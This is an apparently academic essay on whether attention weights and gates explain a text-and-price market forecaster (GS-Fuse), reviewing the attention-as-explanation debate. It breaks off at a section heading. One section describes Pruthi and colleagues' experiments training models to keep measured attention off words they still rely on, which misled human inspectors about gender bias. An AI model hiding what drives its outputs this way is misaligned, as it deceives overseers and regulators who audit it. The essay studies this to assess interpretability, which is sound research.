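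$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial u_k}=a_j(\delta_{jk}-a_k)$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the losses and summing gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_k}=a_k(\ell_k-L)$$

Training lowers a score when this gradient is positive and raises it when negative. Salience therefore shifts from tokens that are harder to match than the weighted average to tokens that are easier to match.

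Suppose an announcement has three tokens, "elevated", "inflation" and "June", with salience 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and matching losses of 2, 1 and 0.5. Then $L$ = 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4, and the gradients are:

- "elevated": 0.5 × (2 − 1.4) = 0.30
- "inflation": 0.3 × (1 − 1.4) = −0.12
- "June": 0.2 × (0.5 − 1.4) = −0.18

If each score moves by the full amount of its gradient, the new salience values are 0.39, 0.36 and 0.25, and the loss falls to 1.26. Repeating the step with the same matching losses would eventually give nearly all the salience to "June", whether or not it helps to predict the market, because it has the lowest matching loss.

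Oddly, leaving a token out of the anchor set can strengthen the push to raise its score. If "June" were left out, its loss would count as zero, $L$ would be 1.3, and its gradient would be 0.2 × (0 − 1.3) = −0.26, a stronger push than before. In the real model, tokens just below the cut-off would tend to rise until they displaced an anchor and started to incur a loss. The cut-off is also generous, since 256 anchors cover about 30 to 50 percent of the tokens in a typical script.

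The matching losses also change during training. Training mostly improves the match of tokens that already have high salience, because their losses have more weight. A word could therefore become easy to match because it started with a high score, and $w$ is normally initialized at random. Training the model several times from different starting points and comparing the highlights would show how much they depend on initialization.

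### Matching words to prices from before the release

Zhang and colleagues describe the alignment as a link between text and "future market trajectories" and say it lets the model find the passages that account for observed market reactions. But their equations use the price window that ends at the moment of release. Those prices can reflect investors' expectations or a leak, but not the reaction to the published text.

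One possible reason a word is easy to match with earlier prices is that it reveals the period. Prices behaved differently in 2009, 2020 and 2023, so a reference to a near-zero policy rate or to a particular year narrows down which price window belongs to the text. Such a reference would help distinguish one event from another even if investors already knew everything it conveyed. This is a guess about what the model learns, but it would be easy to test by removing dates and rate levels from the texts, retraining, and checking whether the matching loss rises.

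The case for the highlights is stronger than the token loss suggests. The salience score is computed from the token vectors $h_j$, which come from a projection head that the forecasting loss has shaped. In the second training stage, GS-Fuse also learns to predict the prices after an announcement from the text alone. Features that help the forecast may therefore stand out in $h_j$, and $w$ may pick up some of them. A market's response can also depend on how prices moved beforehand. Salience may well be correlated with importance to the forecast, but the equations do not guarantee it.

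If the code used later prices in the alignment, contrary to the printed equations, the salience score would be closer to a measure of market reaction, but it would still not be used to compute the forecast.

### What the gate measures

Unlike the word scores, the gate is used in computing every forecast. A small network takes $t$ and $s$ as input and outputs 1,024 gate values between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues report the average of these values as the gate's "openness". Because openness is a single figure for the whole text, readers can't use it to tell which words matter, however informative the gate is.

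They had good reasons for giving the gate its own training signal. *Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion* (2017), the work they cite for gated fusion, tested a gate on artificial data in which a hidden variable determined which of two inputs carried the useful information. The gate learned to follow the useful input and ignore the noise. Real data proved more difficult. *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning* (2019) reported that the weights of an existing gated design, NetGated, were often unstable and failed to track the importance of each sensor, and that the design sometimes did worse than models without a gate. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that a gate trained only on forecast error may rely on spurious correlations or on whichever data type dominates.

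Their remedy borrows from Granger causality, a criterion in econometrics. One series Granger-causes another if its past values improve forecasts of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. For each event, GS-Fuse computes a full forecast from the mixture $z$ and a "price-only" forecast from $s$, using the same decoder. The difference in squared error is the utility of the text:

$$\Delta=\text{error}_{\text{price-only}}-\text{error}_{\text{full}}$$

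Training then pushes the average gate towards the target

$$r=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\text{average }|\Delta|}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps 0 to 0.5, large positive numbers to nearly 1 and large negative numbers to nearly 0. Zhang and colleagues also cap the ratio at ±6. An event for which the text helps by exactly the average amount has a target of 0.73, and one for which it hurts by that amount has a target of 0.27. At forecast time the outcome is unknown, so the gate has to estimate the usefulness of the text from the text and prices themselves.

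Three features of this target affect how to read a gate value. First, the neutral value is 0.5. The formula gives redundant text a $\Delta$ of zero and therefore a target of 0.5, although Zhang and colleagues write that such text leads to a target near 0. Only harmful text comes near 0. Second, the target is relative, because the formula divides by the average gap. If the text's effect on every error shrank to a thousandth of its present size, the targets would barely change. Third, a fully closed gate makes $z$ equal to $s$, so the two forecasts coincide, $\Delta$ is zero and the target is again 0.5. The gate loss therefore pushes a closed gate open, even when the text is worthless.

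| Asset, two-day forecasts | Average text gate | MSE, price-only branch | MSE, full model | Reduction in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 51.55% | 6.70 | 6.60 | 1.5% |
| Dow Jones | 52.89% | 18.53 | 18.16 | 2.0% |
| One-month Treasury yield | 60.68% | 3.99 | 3.84 | 3.8% |

The errors in the table are in units of 0.0001. The asset with the highest average gate also gains most from the full model, as expected if the gate tracks how useful the text is. Zhang and colleagues find this economically plausible because short-term interest rates respond strongly to macroeconomic news. But the S&P 500's gate of 51.55 percent is barely above neutral, and it does not mean that half of the forecast comes from the announcement.

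There is also little sign that the gate opens for some announcements and closes for others. For the two stock indices, the values cluster between about 0.51 and 0.53, and within each asset they hardly differ between types of announcement, although monetary policy and inflation releases are slightly higher. A gate that did not distinguish between individual events would produce similar values. If half the targets were 0.73 and half 0.27, and the network could not predict which applied, it would minimize the gate loss by always outputting 0.5. However, the average may hide variation among the 1,024 entries. In the classifier for text and images presented in *PQFA* (2026), the gate varied much more between feature dimensions than between examples.

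Even a gate that varied strongly might have little effect on the forecast. The mixture can be written as

$$z=s+\alpha\odot(t-s)$$

so the gate matters only as far as $t$ and $s$ differ. The contrastive loss for whole events trains GS-Fuse to make them point in similar directions. If the two vectors were identical, every gate value would give the same forecast.

*Segregate, Refine, Integrate* (2026) shows a more convincing way to check a gate, using a model that judges sentiment from several kinds of data. When the researchers removed the video from its input, the video gates closed and the audio gates opened, without any training signal for this behaviour. This is evidence that the gates respond to which inputs are available, but measuring how much the model depends on an input also requires looking at its output. *PQFA* likewise distinguishes removing an input, which tests what the whole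 model depends on, from reading gate values, which describe how the model routes information when every input is present.

### How free of text is the price-only branch?

As printed, the price-only branch has access to the text, so the gains of 1.5 to 3.8 percent do not isolate the text's value. The branch forecasts from $s$, which comes from the cross-attention in which price steps weigh the tokens. Each price step therefore receives a weighted average of word vectors, and pooling combines these averages into one vector.

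Taken literally, the equations nearly swap the labels. The "price" vector $s$ consists of token values, with weights that depend on prices, and the "event" vector $t$ consists of price values, with weights that depend on tokens. The gate labelled "text" would then give weight to a vector built from prices. Transformers usually add each query's original vector back after attention, through a skip connection, and if GS-Fuse does this, $s$ contains both prices and text. The paper mentions no such connection. With or without it, $s$ contains text, so GS-Fuse's $\Delta$ is not the comparison that Granger causality requires, in which the restricted forecast excludes the extra series. *PQFA* similarly treats its own gate values as weights between two already mixed streams, not as the causal importance of raw text and images.

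The error figures fit this reading. For the same two-day forecasts of the S&P 500, Zhang and colleagues report an MSE of 85.06 for MOMENT on its own and 6.70 for the price-only branch, which uses MOMENT as its encoder. For the Dow the figures are 538.6 and 18.53, and for the one-month yield 19.93 and 3.99. In their ablation, a version of GS-Fuse that uses only prices did markedly worse than every version that combined prices with text. A branch without any text ought to perform similarly to that version, but the price-only branch's error is within 4 percent of the full model's.

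Differences in how the models were set up and trained, and not only text inside $s$, might account for much of the gap. The branch shares its decoder with the full model and uses layers that the other losses helped train, while the separate MOMENT baseline followed a different training schedule. The full model's advantage in predicting direction is also far smaller than its advantage in MSE. For two-day S&P 500 forecasts, its directional score is 56.03 percent, against 52.37 percent for MOMENT alone. This makes it harder to attribute a thirteenfold fall in MSE to better use of the announcements.

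The internal comparison shows that adding $t$ to the mixture reduces the error slightly when $s$ already contains text. The ablation is stronger evidence that the announcement matters, because it shows that text and prices together do much better than prices alone. Feeding the price-only branch a different announcement with the same prices would show directly whether that branch depends on the text. Zhang and colleagues call the gate's training signal a measure of predictive utility and say that it falls short of a full structural causal claim, partly because they don't model every confounding influence.

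### Better accuracy and better highlights

The ablation does not show that the highlights are right, even though the model forecasts better when it learns to match words with prices. Research on answering questions about images shows why. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a model to rely on the parts of a picture that people consider relevant. Both had raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points on a test designed to prevent guessing from the wording of the question. Their developers credited the gain to the model's use of the relevant parts of the picture.

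Shrestha and colleagues retrained the model with the wrong places:

| Image regions used in training | Accuracy with HINT | Accuracy with SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Regions people consider relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, changing during training | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The model scored 40.1 percent without HINT or SCR, so training on meaningless regions was enough to produce the entire gain. The differences between relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss worked as regularization, which kept the model from fitting the training data too closely. Accuracy on the training questions had fallen from 84.0 percent to about 70–76 percent. The model reached 48.9 percent with a crude penalty that pushed all answer scores towards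 zero without using the pictures. Even after training on the relevant regions, the region that most affected a correct answer was among the three most relevant in only 30 percent of cases for HINT and 20 percent for SCR.

GS-Fuse's token loss could help in the same way. It gives the projection heads a second task, which can keep them from fitting chance patterns in the training data whether or not the word matches mean anything. The image test changed the mix of answers between training and testing, which rewards any method that weakens a model's reliance on patterns from training. GS-Fuse's case is different, but the same control would work. Zhang and colleagues could retrain GS-Fuse with randomly chosen anchor tokens, or with each text matched to the prices of another event. If the forecasts improved just as much, the choice of words would have contributed nothing to the gain. If they improved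 only with the real anchors and prices, word matching would have improved training, but the finished model would still compute its forecasts without the salience scores.

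## Experiments that change the attention weights

Attention weights are used to compute a model's output, so researchers can change them in a trained model and measure how much the output changes. Changing GS-Fuse's salience scores would not affect its forecasts, which are computed without them. In 2019, several teams experimented with changing the attention weights in text classifiers and reached conflicting conclusions. Their arguments are also relevant to forecasting models that use cross-attention.

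### Different highlights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and whether very different weights give a different prediction. Both should be true if attention weights show why a model made its prediction.

Their models had one attention layer, between an encoder and a final layer that made the prediction. The main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector can carry information from the whole text. For comparison, they trained models whose encoder processed each word without its context. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news stories and hospital discharge notes, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

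For each text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One used gradients, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The other used how much the output changed when they removed each word in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

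| Dataset | Attention and gradients, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradients, encoder without context | Attention and leaving a word out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| AG News (business or world) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes, from discharge notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |

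The ranges cover the two classes in each dataset. A τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on about 69 percent of word pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder caused the disagreement, because it mixes information from different words before the model applies attention.

One objection is that most words in a long review hardly matter, so their ranking is close to random, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but pointed out that it should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leaving words out. On every dataset but one, those two measures agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. A deeper objection is that neither measure is a ground truth for how much a word matters. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), cites a later comparison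 in which five established explanation methods agreed only slightly with one another. When two rankings disagree, at least one is a poor guide to what the other measures, but the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

Jain and Wallace then kept the word vectors fixed, shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. In one film review, the highlighted word was "waste", as in "what a waste of time", and the model put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

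They also used an optimizer to search for the most misleading weights for each text, meaning those furthest from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights at a distance close to 0.69. In the film review, the highlight moved from "waste" to "was", and the output was still 0.01.

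This can happen when every word has a similar score. The classifier takes a weighted average of the words' scores and converts it to a probability with the logistic function. Suppose the encoder has spread information about the reviewer's displeasure so evenly that every word scores between −5 and −4. The average then also lies between −5 and −4, whatever the weights, so the probability lies between 0.007 and 0.018.

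The logistic function also hides some changes in the average score. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.02 takes a change of 0.70 in that score, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 takes only 0.04. A fixed limit of 0.01 on the change in probability therefore allows much larger score changes when the prediction is confident. Most price forecasting models don't compress their output this way, so the same change in weights could have a more visible effect on their forecasts.

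The Diabetes notes were an exception. When the model diagnosed diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal, and the search found few very different sets of weights that left the output nearly unchanged. Jain and Wallace conjectured that a few words in these notes indicate the disease almost by themselves. An announcement with one decisive phrase might behave the same way, depending on how far the encoder had spread the phrase's information to other positions in the text.

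### Removing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever words those vectors represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran only the final layer. Their classifiers sorted questions into ten topics or predicted ratings from reviews. Some applied attention to all the words at once, and others first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences.

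The results for single weights were fairly favourable to attention. Removing the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, and in most exceptions the two weights were almost equal. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, makes the results sound worse than they were when it describes this study as finding that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused "catastrophic failures". However, the effects of removing even the highest weight were often tiny. In the sentence-level models with recurrent encoders, removing the most heavily weighted sentence left the predicted class unchanged for 85 to 91 percent of texts, even though most texts had ten sentences or fewer.

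Serrano and Smith then removed weights one at a time until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. Suppose a classifier predicts that bond yields will rise if the weighted average of its sentence scores is above zero. A statement has three sentences, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0.2, 2 and −1, so the average is 0.5. Removing the most heavily weighted sentence raises the average to 0.8, and the prediction changes only after the second most heavily weighted sentence is also removed. Removing the sentence that scores 2 first lowers the average to −0.14 and changes the prediction immediately.

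In this example, the gradient of the average with respect to each weight is the sentence's score, so a gradient ranking would start with the right sentence. Serrano and Smith found the same pattern in real classifiers. In each of the 16 models whose encoder used context, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals to change the decision outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of these models, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts. Models trained without such an encoder required far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion about recurrent encoders.

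Many models did not change their decision until most of the attention weights were removed. This alone does not prove that the ranking by attention is wrong. A text can make the same point in several places, and even with a perfect ranking, the weights on all of them would have to be removed. The comparison with gradients is stronger evidence, because it shows that removing a smaller set of weights would often have changed the decision.

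Zeroing a word's attention weight also doesn't fully remove the word, because its neighbours' vectors still contain information about it. Serrano and Smith's criterion, whether the predicted class changes, is coarse because it misses many smaller changes in the output. They warned that it would not suit tasks where almost anything changes the answer. Forecasting is such a task, so the natural measure is the size of the change.

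### Weights belong to the model that computes them

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Training adjusts the layers that compute the weights together with the layers that use them. Inserting other weights by hand therefore creates a different model from the one that was trained, and nothing shows that any trained model would produce those weights. The search could also choose new weights for every text. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights while holding only one output steady, which makes it unsurprising that alternatives exist.

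Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention provides one of possibly several explanations, so finding a second does not make the first false. If "by a quarter point" would indicate a rate increase just as well, a highlight on "raises" can still correctly identify the vector the model drew on, but it does not show that the forecast would change without that word.

The uniqueness argument is therefore a strong objection to using attention to predict what would happen if a word were missing, but a weak one to treating attention as a record of where the model put its weight. The two sides came closer on this point in later exchanges, as Jain and Wiegreffe recount in their joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). Jain's side agreed that several valid causes can exist, but asked whether attention reveals which of them the model used.

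Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed four tests of their own and ran them on the same recurrent classifiers and six of the same datasets. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

They began by retraining the classifier with equal weights on all words. It scored 0.960 on AG News, against 0.964 with learned weights, and 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, against 0.942. Shuffling the weights on these datasets therefore reveals little about attention in general, because the models work almost as well without it. Equal weights lowered the score more on the hospital-note datasets, Diabetes (0.706 against 0.775) and Anemia (0.899 against 0.938), and on IMDB (0.879 against 0.902). Developers of forecasting models could easily run this test. If a model with equal weights forecasts just as well, the pattern in an attention highlight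 has added nothing to accuracy. If it forecasts worse, the learned weights improve accuracy on average, but any particular highlight could still be misleading.

Next, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much this alone changes the attention weights. On SST, a set of short film reviews, the weights were surprisingly stable. On Diabetes, they varied widely for notes of patients without the disease. This makes sense because no word in such a note proves that diabetes is absent, but the model must still distribute its attention weights across the words. A central bank statement that contains no news could produce equally arbitrary highlights. However, the test doesn't show whether the weights are accurate explanations, since stable weights can still be a poor guide to what the output depends on, and weights may vary because the models really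 do work differently.

### An adversary that is a real model

The third test answered the complaint about weights inserted by hand. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while computing different weights for itself. For each text it minimized

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where $\hat y_a$ and $\alpha_a$ are the adversary's prediction and weights, and $\hat y_b$ and $\alpha_b$ are the original's. TVD measures the gap between the predictions and KL the gap between the weights. A larger $\lambda$ rewards the adversary more for moving its weights away. The distances in brackets below are again Jensen–Shannon divergences, with a maximum of 0.69.

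| Dataset | Original model, F1 | Moderate adversary, F1 (distance) | Strong adversary, $\lambda=0.001$, F1 (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 (0.41) | 0.690 (0.65) |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 (0.48) | 0.938 (0.58) |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 (0.51) | 0.815 (0.62) |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 (0.41) | 0.905 (0.62) |

Adversaries with quite different attention weights exist for all four datasets, and most lose little accuracy. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should worry anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation. But for most datasets the adversary's predictions differed more from the original model's than they had in Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search, so that search had exaggerated how much the weights can change without affecting predictions. On Diabetes, where equal weights also hurt performance the most, the strong adversary lost a good deal of accuracy,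 so the weights seem harder to change without losing accuracy when a model depends on attention.

A successful adversary shows that good predictions do not guarantee a faithful highlight, because another model can predict equally well with a very different one. The original highlight may still be right, because the adversary has its own encoder and may rely on different evidence, in which case each highlight could be faithful to its own model.

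In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a small network that processes each word without context, and forced it to combine the words using attention weights it had not learned itself. If those weights are higher for informative words, the network should do well.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
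| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Strong adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights worked better than those the small network learned, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights did much worse than the original ones on three datasets, which Wiegreffe and Pinter took as evidence that training had taught the original model something about which words are useful. On Anemia, the two sets of weights did equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed this to the mix of cases and to a handful of highly predictive words that are hard for an adversary to avoid. The Anemia adversary had also stayed closest to the original weights.

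On Diabetes, the small network scored 0.753 with the original model's weights and 0.503 with the adversary's, but the adversary's own F1 had fallen to 0.690, which may explain part of the gap. The IMDB comparison is more convincing because the adversary was as accurate as the original model, and the small network still did far worse with its weights.

But usefulness to another model is different from faithfulness. The IMDB adversary predicted well with weights on apparently uninformative words, presumably because its encoder had moved the information there. Those weights may accurately describe the adversary's own calculation and still be useless to a network that processes words one at a time. Conversely, a highlight could pick out words that predict the market well even if the model based its forecast on something else. The guide test is good evidence that attention weights highlight informative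 words, but only indirect evidence that the model's output depends on them.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, criticized Jain and Wallace's search for a similar reason: since the model never computes the alternative weights, nobody would ever see them as an explanation. They trained models whose real weights would mislead an inspector. They chose tasks in which certain words were needed for high accuracy, and added a penalty for attending to those words:

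$$\mathcal R=-\lambda\log(1-s)$$

where $s$ is the total attention weight on the chosen words. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty is 4.6 when they receive 99 percent of the attention, 0.69 at 50 percent and 0.01 at 1 percent. Nothing in it discourages the model from using the words.

The results below are for BERT, with attention averaged over the heads of the last layer. Pruthi and colleagues kept the chosen words from exchanging information with the other words inside the encoder, so that the model couldn't copy the evidence to other parts of the text.

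| Task and chosen words | Accuracy without the words | Normal training: accuracy (attention on the words) | With the penalty: accuracy (attention on the words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or other physician; gender words | 95.0% | 97.2% (13.9%) | 97.2% (under 0.001%) |
| Gender of a biography's subject; gender words | 72.8% | 100% (80.8%) | 99.9% (under 0.001%) |
| Film review plus an unrelated sentence; the review | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.6% (under 0.001%) |
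| Reference letters; rank and percentile | 68.2% | 74.7% (2.6%) | 75.2% (under 0.01%) |

The most striking result is from the film-review task, where BERT was right nine times out of ten with almost no measured attention on the review. The unrelated sentence contains no information about the film, so a model that ignored the review could only guess. Smaller models did not achieve this. A recurrent classifier's accuracy on the same task fell from 76.9 to 61.0 percent, perhaps because it lacked the capacity to predict well while keeping measured attention off the review.

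Pruthi and colleagues tested how the smaller models performed the gender task by setting the remaining attention on gender words to zero after training. The recurrent model still classified over 99 percent of biographies correctly, because its encoder had passed the information to neighbouring words. Accuracy fell to about 50 percent for a model without context, because it had kept a little attention on the gender words and lengthened their vectors to compensate.

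The disguised attention also misled people. Three graduate students looked at highlighted biographies and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction of surgeon or physician. They said yes for 66 percent of predictions with normal attention and for none with disguised attention, although both models relied on gender to reach about 96 percent accuracy. They rated the disguised highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness and the normal ones 3.00. The sample was tiny, but the students agreed with one another almost perfectly.

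These experiments show that a word can influence a model's prediction even when its attention weight is low. They don't show how often attention weights hide such influence by accident, because ordinary training doesn't include the penalty they used. The possibility of hidden influence matters most when the developer has something to gain from the highlight, for instance when a regulator asks whether a trading model uses information it should not.

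Pruthi and colleagues also applied the penalty to English–German translation. Attention on the source words that matched each translated word fell from 20.6 to 7.0 percent. The BLEU score, which compares a translation with a human one, fell only from 24.4 to 23.7, while equal weights gave 18.5. In preliminary experiments on other sequence tasks, a few disguised models beat a model trained without attention even after the researchers switched their attention off. Attention had apparently helped these models learn and was no longer needed. Word matching may similarly help GS-Fuse during training without entering its forecasts.

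### Where the two sides agree

In their 2023 talk, Jain and Wiegreffe found that they had agreed on much. Both wanted explanations that are faithful for individual predictions, and both had found alternative weights that left predictions nearly unchanged. Both now say that attention can be a faithful explanation in recurrent models, depending on the dataset and the model, and that plausibility needs separate testing. They also showed how the same evidence could support either side. On one dataset, the adversary's predictions diverged quickly as its weights moved away from the original model's, which suggests that the weights are hard to manipulate. But the differences in prediction were small in absolute terms and the weights varied a lot between random starts, which suggests that the weights are easy to manipulate.

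The remaining dispute is mostly about what an explanation has to do. The guide test is encouraging for someone who wants to know which words tend to be informative. These experiments are much less helpful for finding out what a particular forecast depended on, which requires checking the model that made it.

### Two inputs, many layers

The models in this debate have a single layer of attention and usually read a single text, unlike most current forecasting models.

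*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that replacing learned attention weights with equal ones made little difference when a model classified a single text, but much more when it compared two sentences or translated one. According to Bibal and colleagues, altering the learned weights in these two-text tasks also reduced performance considerably, and the weights agreed better with other measures of importance. A forecaster that uses price data to weight the words of an announcement is more like the two-text models, because what it takes from the text depends on a second input. The single-text results may therefore understate how much its attention weights matter. This inference rests on similar design, and tests on forecasters are better evidence.

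A different problem arises in models with many layers, where changing one set of attention weights among thousands may do nothing simply because the others carry the same information. Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that a language model with 40 layers and 40 heads produces about 160,000 sets of attention weights for a text of 100 tokens. Naim and Asher point out that Jain and Wallace altered a single list of weights, whereas each transformer head has a table of them.

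Experiments on transformers have therefore changed many sets of attention weights at once. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaced attention tables in pretrained language models with constant ones that ignore the text being read. Replacing half of them caused no major loss in performance in almost all cases. Replacing all of them lowered performance by 8 percent on average and by at most 20 percent. The later layers were trained for each task with the constant tables, so they could adapt. The result shows that such models can do without much of their text-dependent attention, but they may still use it when they have it.

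The effect of changing attention weights also depends on the layer's depth. *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) found that giving every token equal weight in deep layers barely affected performance, while much smaller changes in shallow layers could make it collapse. The paper attributes this partly to vectors growing as they pass through the model, so that a late layer can alter them only slightly. Developers often take highlights from the last layer because it is closest to the output, but this result suggests that its weights may matter least. A separate cross-attention layer on top of a language model is a different case, because it may be the only route from the text to the forecast.

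### Recent tests on language models

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention to chosen tokens instead of removing it. They added a bonus to the raw attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every layer and head of four small language models. Attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 percent in the two models for which they report figures. GPT-2 and the smaller of two Llama models did not improve significantly. OPT improved when the relevant word was near and got worse when it was further away, with a net effect of about zero. The larger Llama model got worse, but that result comes from only two runs.

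By contrast, inserting new commas between clauses helped some of the models. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because they confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions away, while many of the disappointing results concern distances of 40 to 90. All the models had fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, and the experiment provides little evidence about content words such as "raises".

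*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted different messages into a language model's context, without editing any weights, and compared the attention each message received with its effect on behaviour. Across 36 matched cases, a scrambled message received the most attention but had no effect, while the only message that had an effect received less. Messages with more unusual words seemed to receive more attention. Since the messages differed in wording as well as in attention, the result shows only that attention predicted influence poorly, and only for one layer's weights averaged over heads.

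A theorem in *Beyond Correlation* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, shows why such a mismatch is possible. Jain and Wallace had found different weights that produce the same output. The theorem shows the converse, that two attention networks with identical weights can respond differently when one token's vector is set to zero, because their values differ. The paper adds that this does not make methods based on the model's response better in practice.

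*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) still zeroes attention weights, in this case to estimate how much one step in a language model's written reasoning affects what the model writes later. Like Serrano and Smith, the researchers set the step's attention weights to zero and rescale the others, but they do so in all the heads of a transformer block. They call this an approximation, because the model wrote the later steps when it could still attend to the removed step, and the vectors for those later steps still carry some of its content. Similarly, if a forecaster stopped attending to "raises" after its language model had processed the whole announcement, the vectors for the other words would still carry some of that word's content.

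## Experiments that delete or rewrite words

Deleting a word before the text enters the encoder also keeps its content out of the other words' vectors, which setting its attention weight to zero does not do. But the model may handle a text with missing words poorly, and its forecast may then change for reasons that have little to do with the word's importance.

### Deletion scores, and how to adapt them to forecasts

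Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time and scores each word by how much the output changes. A 500-token statement takes 501 runs of the model, including one with the full text. Highlights usually mark several words, so it also makes sense to test those words as a group.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed two scores for this purpose. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a classifier gives to its predicted class after reading text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

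$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words. If the probability is 0.90 with the full text, 0.30 without the highlighted words and 0.85 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency.

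Most methods score every token, so the tester has to decide how many tokens count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent in turn and averaged the results. They also repeated the test with random scores, because deleting a fifth of any text is likely to change the output somewhat.

A forecast is a number that can move either way when words disappear, so the natural adaptation is to take the difference between two forecasts. If $F(x,p)$ is the forecast from text $x$ and price history $p$, then

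$$C=F(x,p)-F(x\setminus r,\,p),\qquad S=F(x,p)-F(r,p)$$

The size of $C$ should be large and the size of $S$ small. If the model forecasts a whole price path, the tester can average the sizes of the differences over the steps, so that a rise in the first hour doesn't cancel out a fall in the second. Here is an invented example, in which a model forecasts how far a stock index will move over two hours:

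| Text given to the model, with the same prices | Forecast |
|---|---|
| "Committee raises rates by a quarter point; inflation remains elevated" | −0.50% |
| Without "raises" | −0.48% |
| Without "by a quarter point" | −0.47% |
| Without "raises" and "by a quarter point" | −0.15% |
| Only "raises" | −0.37% |
| Only "raises" and "by a quarter point" | −0.40% |
| No text | −0.05% |

Suppose the highlight marks "raises" and "by a quarter point". Then $C$ is −0.50 − (−0.15) = −0.35 percentage points, and $S$ is −0.50 − (−0.40) = −0.10 points. The whole text moves the forecast by −0.45 points, so deleting the highlighted words removes most of the text's effect, and the highlight does well on both scores.

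These scores compare forecasts with each other, not with what the market did. Measuring the change in forecast error would show whether the words made the model more accurate.

### Why deleting one word at a time misses repeated information

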